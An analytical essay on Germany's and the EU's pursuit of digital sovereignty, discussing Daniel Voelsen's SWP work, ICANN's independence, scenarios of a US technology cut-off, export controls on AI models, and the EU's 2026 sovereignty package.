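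He thought the EU could keep its rules if it accepted a long conflict, which would probably bring higher tariffs or less military cooperation. That required its governments to agree on why digital policy mattered, and they did not. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, was toying with leaving the EU's satellite project, IRIS², and committing her country to Musk's Starlink. European governments were also considering measures against secure encryption, which Voelsen feared from Washington too. EU governments were arguing over "chat control", a plan that put such encryption in doubt by proposing to search private messages for criminal material, and Britain was openly challenging secure encryption.

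The EU can sometimes act even when its members disagree. CSIS points to the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that allows it to retaliate against economic pressure with measures such as heavy taxes on American technology companies. To use it, the Commission needs the consent of 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the population, so Italy alone could not block it. A majority would still have to be willing to confront the United States. Meanwhile, the EU has postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, though American pressure may not be the only reason.

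### What Germany could do alone

At the national level, Voelsen distinguishes a long-term task from one for the next few years. Over decades, Germany could use research funding, public contracts and private initiative to regain some technological independence. He again rejects autarky and argues that Germany should build up its own capabilities and buy hardware and software from a wider range of suppliers, which requires reliable long-term funding.

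Sooner than that, Voelsen argues, it should make its essential digital infrastructure so "sovereign" that the US government cannot use it as leverage. He names public administration, communication networks, digital identities and the digital public sphere. This comes close to a definition, though he does not present it as one, in which a system is sovereign if no foreign government could force concessions by threatening to disrupt it. The definition follows from his 2021 criterion of political dependence and, unlike the Bundesbank's, does not require Germany to build the system itself.

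Voelsen compares the scale of the task with leaving nuclear power or Russian gas, and warns of resistance at home, extra costs and a conflict with Trump. Germany took more than twenty years to leave nuclear power, but Russia cut off most of its gas within months in 2022, and Germany could then burn gas from elsewhere in the same boilers. A ministry that changes its software has to convert files, retrain staff and replace programs that work only with the old system, so a slow exit like the nuclear one would suit it better.

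Voelsen also uses the comparison in place of a cost estimate. The best-known figures are too broad to help. The German Marshall Fund's *A Transatlantic Tech Partnership* warns that technological sovereignty could cost Europe more than €4 trillion, but a German minister could not use that figure to work out the cost of securing four areas.

Voelsen also does not provide a test for when a system is sovereign enough. Suppose a state government runs open-source office software in its own data centre, on American processors and with an American firewall. The US government could no longer switch off its e-mail, but might still block spare parts and updates. Whether that gives the US leverage depends on how long the state government could manage without them. A usable test would have to specify how long an interruption each service could tolerate, perhaps a few days for a register office and none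 for the police.

The digital public sphere is the hardest of the four areas because a minister cannot order citizens to leave X the way he can replace the software in an office. Germany could enforce EU law against the platforms or support alternatives, but Voelsen does not say what would make public debate sovereign. He needed to explain this because the governments that most often claim sovereignty over public debate are the authoritarian ones he had warned about in 2021. His stated purpose of protecting democracy is not enough to distinguish his position from theirs, since a censor could claim the same purpose.

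### Is the United States another China?

The German Marshall Fund objects that Europe's sovereignty debate treats the United States and China as equivalent threats. American companies can challenge their government in court, and Microsoft has promised to do so if anyone orders it to suspend its European cloud operations. A 2017 Chinese law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services, and the companies can hardly refuse. American companies would also lose money by cutting off their European customers. Anyone who wants to replace American technology quickly and on a large scale will find mostly Chinese products.

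Voelsen wrote before much of this debate and does not answer the objection directly, but he does not equate the United States with China. He calls TikTok no less problematic than its American rivals and says pressure from Washington adds to pressure from Beijing. He would probably reply that the American safeguards are weakening. He cites Vance's claim that courts have no business controlling the president's "legitimate power", and notes that no company head publicly defended the judges.

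The legal difference between the two countries gives an authority little protection in an emergency, because a court may need months to rule on an order and the authority needs its e-mail the same morning. Microsoft's promise covers the suspension of cloud services, but Voelsen's example concerns missing security updates. The German Marshall Fund itself reports that American sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court restricted their use of credit cards and e-mail. However, those sanctions affected a few individuals, and cutting off a whole country would cost the companies far more.

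The point about substitutes is harder to answer. Voelsen wants more suppliers and more European capacity, but he expects that capacity to take decades to build. A government in a hurry could easily replace its dependence on the United States with dependence on China.

The German Marshall Fund wants governments to decide which technologies they must control themselves and which they can safely buy from trusted partners, much as Voelsen proposed in 2021. But the two sides disagree about whether the United States is still a trusted partner. The German government's actions suggest it still trusts the United States, at least for some purposes. In June 2026 Germany and the EU joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths.

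### Who keeps the internet's address book

ICANN is the only global institution for which Voelsen was ready to risk a conflict with Washington, although he had criticized it earlier. *Der Streit um die Domain .org* (Voelsen 2020) covers the planned sale of the non-profit registry for .org addresses to an investment firm. Many civil society groups use these addresses and feared higher prices and political restrictions. Voelsen concluded that ICANN lacked the legitimacy to settle such contested political questions.

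In 2025 Voelsen worried that ICANN might lose its independence. During Trump's first term, officials had considered restoring the American supervision that ended in 2016. Voelsen feared that if the United States restored it now, other states would leave the common address system and the global internet would break apart. He advised Germany and the EU to follow the debate in Washington closely and, if necessary, to withstand a dispute over it. He expected them to find many allies, and suggested exploring cooperation with California, ICANN's home state. He did not explain what a state government could do if the federal government acted under federal law.

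A year later, Voelsen no longer relied on California. In a chapter of Lippert and Mair's *With, Without, Against Washington* (March 2026), Alexandra Paulus and Voelsen recommend that the German government press for moving ICANN's headquarters out of US jurisdiction. In one of their scenarios, the US Department of Commerce takes direct control of ICANN.

Moving ICANN would address the legal problem more directly than an alliance with California. But the two do not say where ICANN should go, or how it could leave if Washington objected. SpaceDaily reported that before the UN review of December 2025, some proposals would have taken the management of internet addresses away from ICANN, and that its head, Kurtis Lindqvist, defended the existing model. If Germany reopened the question of where ICANN belongs, governments that want to control it themselves would have an opportunity to say so. An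 attempt to move it might also provoke the American takeover it was meant to prevent, at a time when the American delegation at the UN still professed support for the multistakeholder model.

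## 2026: preparing for coercion without adopting the logic of power politics

The takeover of ICANN is one event in a longer scenario about how Washington might use Europe's dependence on American technology. Paulus and Voelsen wrote the scenario for their chapter in Lippert and Mair's volume, where they also list possible German and EU responses. A month later, in April 2026, the SWP published a chapter by Voelsen alone, in which he warns of the risks of treating technology mainly as an instrument of power between states. A government that takes both chapters seriously has to prepare for a contest without helping to bring it about.

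### Hidden pressure and open confrontation

Paulus and Voelsen begin with a scenario of hidden pressure. Washington demands that European troops secure a "peace treaty" for Ukraine that Trump and Putin have negotiated alone, and that Greenland become American for a symbolic price. The EU refuses. Over the next few weeks, several German authorities lose access to their online office software, and problems with cloud services reduce carmakers' output. A disinformation campaign on social media blames the German government. Similar disruptions occur elsewhere in Europe. The Trump administration makes no public comment, but its diplomats say further restrictions will follow unless Berlin presses other EU members to give in.

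The secrecy would make it harder for Europe to respond. The EU can retaliate only if enough of its members agree, and many would hesitate as long as the failures might be accidents.

In the other scenario, the conflict is public. An economic crisis in the United States sets off a financial crisis in France, and uncertainty spreads through Europe. Someone then leaks a chat in which senior European Commission staff call Trump "vain, insecure and simply stupid". American companies withhold software updates, and the US military's Cyber Command exploits the unpatched flaws to hinder the EU institutions. European companies have trouble reaching American cloud services, especially for AI. After the US Department of Commerce takes control of ICANN, Greenland's government websites disappear from the internet. Paulus and Voelsen consider this scenario improbable but no longer rule it out.

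Rudolph (2025), in *A ‘Kill Switch’ Could Shutter Europe’s Access to US Tech. Here’s How*, explains which powers a president could use. Rudolph, who once headed a cybersecurity unit at the White House, describes three routes:

- The president threatens to cancel the federal contracts of American providers that keep serving certain European customers.
- He declares an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and restricts the transactions. Courts have seldom stopped a president from using this law.
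- He puts European customers, or whole countries, on the Commerce Department's Entity List. American companies then need a licence to supply them.

Rudolph called a complete cut-off a remote possibility because it would damage the dominance of American technology in Europe. His list also suggests a problem with the scenario of hidden pressure, since emergency declarations and the Entity List are public. Washington would probably have to rely on quiet threats to companies instead, and much would then depend on how far the companies' "pact" with Trump goes.

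### Access withdrawn

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos, the newest models of the American AI company Anthropic, and barred foreign nationals from using them. In response, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Two weeks later the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos again, Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and the company restored Fable worldwide. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune.

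Bacherle and Locher, in the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Digitale Außenpolitik* (2026), took the order as final proof that the White House is willing to exploit its advantage. The case is weaker evidence than that, because the official reason was national security, the order came with no known demand on Europe, and Americans lost access too. But it shows how fast a cut-off can happen. A European hospital that relied on Fable would have been without it for 18 days. The order also affected computer security, since Mythos was considered the best model at finding unknown flaws in software.

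Ukraine's experience is closer to the hidden pressure scenario. Besides the reported threat to restrict Starlink during the minerals talks, Bacherle and Locher cite the American company Maxar's decision in 2025 to cut off Ukraine's access to important satellite images, which Maxar attributed to an instruction from the Trump administration. Ukraine was at war and had little to threaten in return. Washington would risk more by treating the EU the same way, because American companies want to keep the EU market.

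### Preparing for a cut-off

Paulus and Voelsen distinguish long-term measures from those that would help Europe in the next crisis. In the long term, they want Europe to depend less on American technology. The EU's cybersecurity agency could build a European database of software flaws. Governments could invest in undersea cables and in power supplies for AI data centres, support open-source projects and start-ups, use public contracts strategically, and deepen partnerships with countries such as Japan. These measures are expensive and slow, so they would not help much if a cut-off came next year.

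They prioritise resilience for the near future. They recommend generous cybersecurity budgets at every level of administration to protect public offices even when many of their systems have unrepaired flaws. Officials should also plan and rehearse how to work without digital systems, for example by issuing birth certificates on paper. The Commission should watch the large American platforms closely enough to penalise or exclude them quickly during a disinformation campaign. Most of these precautions would be useful regardless of who caused the failure. Rehearsing for an American cut-off, for example, would also prepare an office for a ransomware attack.

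The means of pressure are more controversial. The mildest is to recruit skilled workers, including from the United States, where the Trump administration is divided over foreign experts. European governments could also make the companies' pact with Trump less attractive by cancelling contracts, taxing digital services, or restricting and eventually banning American streaming services. In an open confrontation, they could nationalise American companies' European operations, such as data centres. Export control authorities could withhold products that American industry needs, such as chipmaking equipment.

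Paulus and Voelsen do not estimate how well any of these measures would work. A streaming ban would do Europe little harm, but it would hit companies such as Netflix, which do not control Microsoft's software updates. A government that nationalised a data centre would gain the building, the machines and the stored files, but not the engineers and software updates in America that keep the service running. Withholding chip-making equipment could do more damage, but the leading chip producer is TSMC in Taiwan, so Europe might have to harm a Taiwanese company to slow down American AI companies.

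The two also warn that the Trump administration would probably take any such step as an affront, which could worsen the conflict. They conclude that Europe should prepare its measures in advance and fund them properly. This makes sense for measures that build resilience, but preparing means of pressure may itself provoke Washington.

They end by asking whether the "dependency dividend", the money Europe saves by depending on American technology, is still a good deal. They give no figures, but the reasoning is like deciding whether to buy insurance. Suppose Europe saved €10 billion a year and a cut-off would cost it €500 billion. The saving would be worth the risk only if the chance of a cut-off were below 2 per cent a year. The dividend is worth even less than this suggests, because Washington could extract concessions merely by threatening a cut-off.

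### Why technology makes a poor weapon

In his other chapter, published in *The Return of Power Politics to the Market* (2026) by Hilpert, Lohmann and colleagues, Voelsen discusses geoeconomic framing, which treats economic and technological exchange mainly as a contest for power between states. He finds three assumptions behind this view: that governments can and should steer technology in the national interest, that one country's technological gain is another's loss, and that technology is a tool for creating spheres of influence abroad.

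He thinks the first assumption overestimates what governments can do. Innovation needs an open society and international exchange. Nobody can schedule it, and many attempts fail. But governments have to show voters that they are spending public money well, so they tend to fund research that promises quick results, which hinders breakthroughs. Voelsen's best-known example of a more patient approach is DARPA, which the US government founded in 1958 after the shock of Sputnik. DARPA had a budget of $4.1 billion in 2024, about €3.4 billion. Its German counterpart, SPRIND, had €220 million. DARPA's budget was about fifteen times as large, or nearly four times as large per inhabitant.

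The idea of a contest with one winner also doesn't match how companies make technology well. Voelsen repeats his 2021 point about products with parts from many suppliers, and adds that manufacturers can change a car or a machine after delivery by updating its software. Software crosses borders more easily than physical goods, so a country that relies on software for its lead can lose it quickly, unless it isolates itself as radically as North Korea.

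Voelsen's main example is the American attempt to keep advanced AI chips out of China. He finds it plausible that the export controls slowed Chinese AI somewhat, but judges that they did not stop it. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek presented a model that caused a stir, and the shortage of hardware had apparently pushed its developers to improve the software instead. By December 2026 the best models that anyone could download were Chinese, some months behind the leading American ones. This fits his judgement, but it doesn't show how large the gap would have been without the controls.

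The Anthropic case limits his argument about software. A model that people can download is almost impossible to recall, but Fable runs on computers that Anthropic controls, and a single order made it unavailable worldwide. Governments struggle to stop knowledge from spreading but can withdraw a service much more easily. This difference also reconciles the two chapters. The cut-offs that Paulus and Voelsen fear concern cloud services and updates, while the controls that Voelsen doubts are meant to stop another country from learning to build something. A German authority could protect itself from an American cut-off by running a downloaded Chinese model on its own machines, but it would then have to check a product from another rival.

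Voelsen sees another problem with governments using technology companies to build spheres of influence. These companies succeed worldwide partly because customers do not regard them as political, so the more a government uses them for its own ends, the more it endangers the market position that made them useful.

The framing can still become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it gains influence as more governments act on it. In their introduction to the volume, Hilpert and Lohmann describe how this can happen even when nobody wants a conflict. One state takes a precaution, another sees it as a threat and responds, and the response seems to confirm that the precaution was necessary. An emergency plan like the one Voelsen helped write in March could set off the same sequence.

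### Sovereignty in the EU and India

In a later chapter of the April volume, Annegret Bendiek and Tobias Scholz are more comfortable with the language of power. They treat digital sovereignty as something both the EU and India pursue in hardware, software and AI.

India's policy changed in 2020, when Indian and Chinese soldiers fought deadly clashes on the border. India had allowed the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE to bid for its 5G networks, but after the clashes a cabinet committee tightened the rules, and officials cleared neither company. The government also banned more than 200 Chinese apps, including TikTok and WeChat. The case complicates Voelsen's critique, because India's rivalry with China was real. Despite the bans, India remains highly dependent on China and the United States for hardware and AI, and it has put only about $1 billion into AI research and development.

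The EU relies more on the rules of its single market. Its Chips Act of 2023 aims to raise Europe's share of world chip production from about 10 per cent in 2020 to 20 per cent by 2030, with more than €43 billion of public and private investment. In software, the Digital Markets Act imposes the same duties on all very large platforms, wherever they come from. In AI, the EU hopes foreign companies will adopt its standards to keep access to its 450 million consumers.

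Bendiek and Scholz argue that the single market is a significant source of power over the United States because American cloud companies need that market as much as Europe needs the companies. Voelsen recommends much the same rules for a different reason.

### Can Europe keep the two policies apart?

In April, Voelsen called for a long-term innovation policy and stricter use of European competition law, and said Europe could extend that law if necessary. Both measures would weaken the hold of American and Chinese companies on European markets. Europe could justify them by the benefits of competition and innovation, as it did long before Trump, without appealing to power politics. In March, he and Paulus had considered nationalising data centres.

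The dates do not support the idea that he changed his mind. The April chapter uses exchange rates from September 2025, and *The struggle for digital sovereignty (II)* mentions a warning about dependence on the United States that the SWP gave before the Franco-German summit of November 2025. He was probably working on both subjects at about the same time. The chapters also answer different questions, since one is about an emergency and the other about policy in general.

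Voelsen does not explain how the EU can prepare for coercion without adopting the logic of power politics, so what follows is inference. Resilience measures such as backups and paper forms are compatible with that because they threaten nobody. The EU could also keep its means of pressure legally separate from ordinary regulation by defining coercion in advance and using those means only after a formal finding that it has occurred. A competition case against Google would then follow its own rules, whatever the state of relations with Washington. The EU already has a law of this kind, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which it had not used by March 2026, according to Stoll and Falkenberg's chapter in the April volume.

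The separation is unlikely to convince Washington. A threat deters only if the other side knows about it, and once the Trump administration knows that Europe has plans to seize data centres, it may see an ordinary competition fine as the first step towards seizure. Voelsen himself expects the United States and China to treat even competition law as a threat to their power, and says Europe must be willing to endure severe conflicts over it. Washington also links issues that Europe would like to keep separate. Lohmann and Thimm, in Lippert and Mair's volume, attribute the EU's decision to hold back tariffs against the United States to its fear that Trump would abandon Ukraine.

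Europe would still gain something from keeping its defences against coercion separate from its ordinary economic policy. European judges could check whether a fine rested on evidence about the market, and an Indian or Japanese company could see that the rules were not aimed at foreigners. A struggling European manufacturer would also find it harder to present its subsidies as a matter of national defence. The greatest danger is that governments get used to making emergency arguments and start using them for ordinary industrial policy.

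### German and EU policy at the end of 2026

EU policy now openly aims at sovereignty. On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed two laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act, along with a strategy for open-source software and a plan for AI in the energy system. The European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) links these measures to Europe's ambition to become an "AI continent". The laws need approval from the European Parliament and the member governments. When Parliament debated the package on 16 June, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen called for digital independence and long-term technological leadership, according to AK Europa.

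Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists an additional €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, and €100 billion for cloud services, AI and very large AI computing centres. Most of this is money the Commission hopes to mobilise. Open-source software, which Voelsen has recommended since 2021, is to get €2 billion over seven years, less than 0.5 per cent of the total.

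Critics disagree about what is wrong with the package. CISPE, an association of cloud providers, worries about loopholes that would let the big American companies carry on as before, according to TechRadar's *A major shift in how Europe approaches technological sovereignty*. Aline Blankertz (2026) of the SINE Foundation objects that the EU's sovereignty plans copy Trump's belief in the right of the strongest and even deepen Europe's dependence. She would prefer countries to shape technology together for the common good. Her first objection resembles Voelsen's critique of geoeconomic framing, but it hardly applies to the funding for open-source software.

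Germany is meanwhile buying more American technology. On 19 October 2026 the government announced a partnership with the American chipmaker Nvidia, and it reportedly plans to invest at least €100 million to bring Nvidia's chips to Germany. Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026), in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, judged such a partnership sensible but no substitute for Europe's own hardware and software. They thought Europe had the best chance of catching up in specific applications of AI. Chips already in a German data centre would keep working if relations with the United States worsened, but the US government could still block deliveries of the next generation.

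At the government's Digital Summit in November, Chancellor Merz called AI a matter of social policy. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026) replied that his government mostly pursues industrial policy and that dependence on big technology companies is growing. At the summit, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, presented a paper setting out the ministries' agreed goals, indicators and measures for making Germany an "AI nation" by 2030. The same organisation's *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026) considers it more of a report than a strategy and points out that 2030 is a year after the current parliamentary term ends. Voelsen had warned in April that governments lose public trust when they announce technological leadership without planning for the resources it requires.
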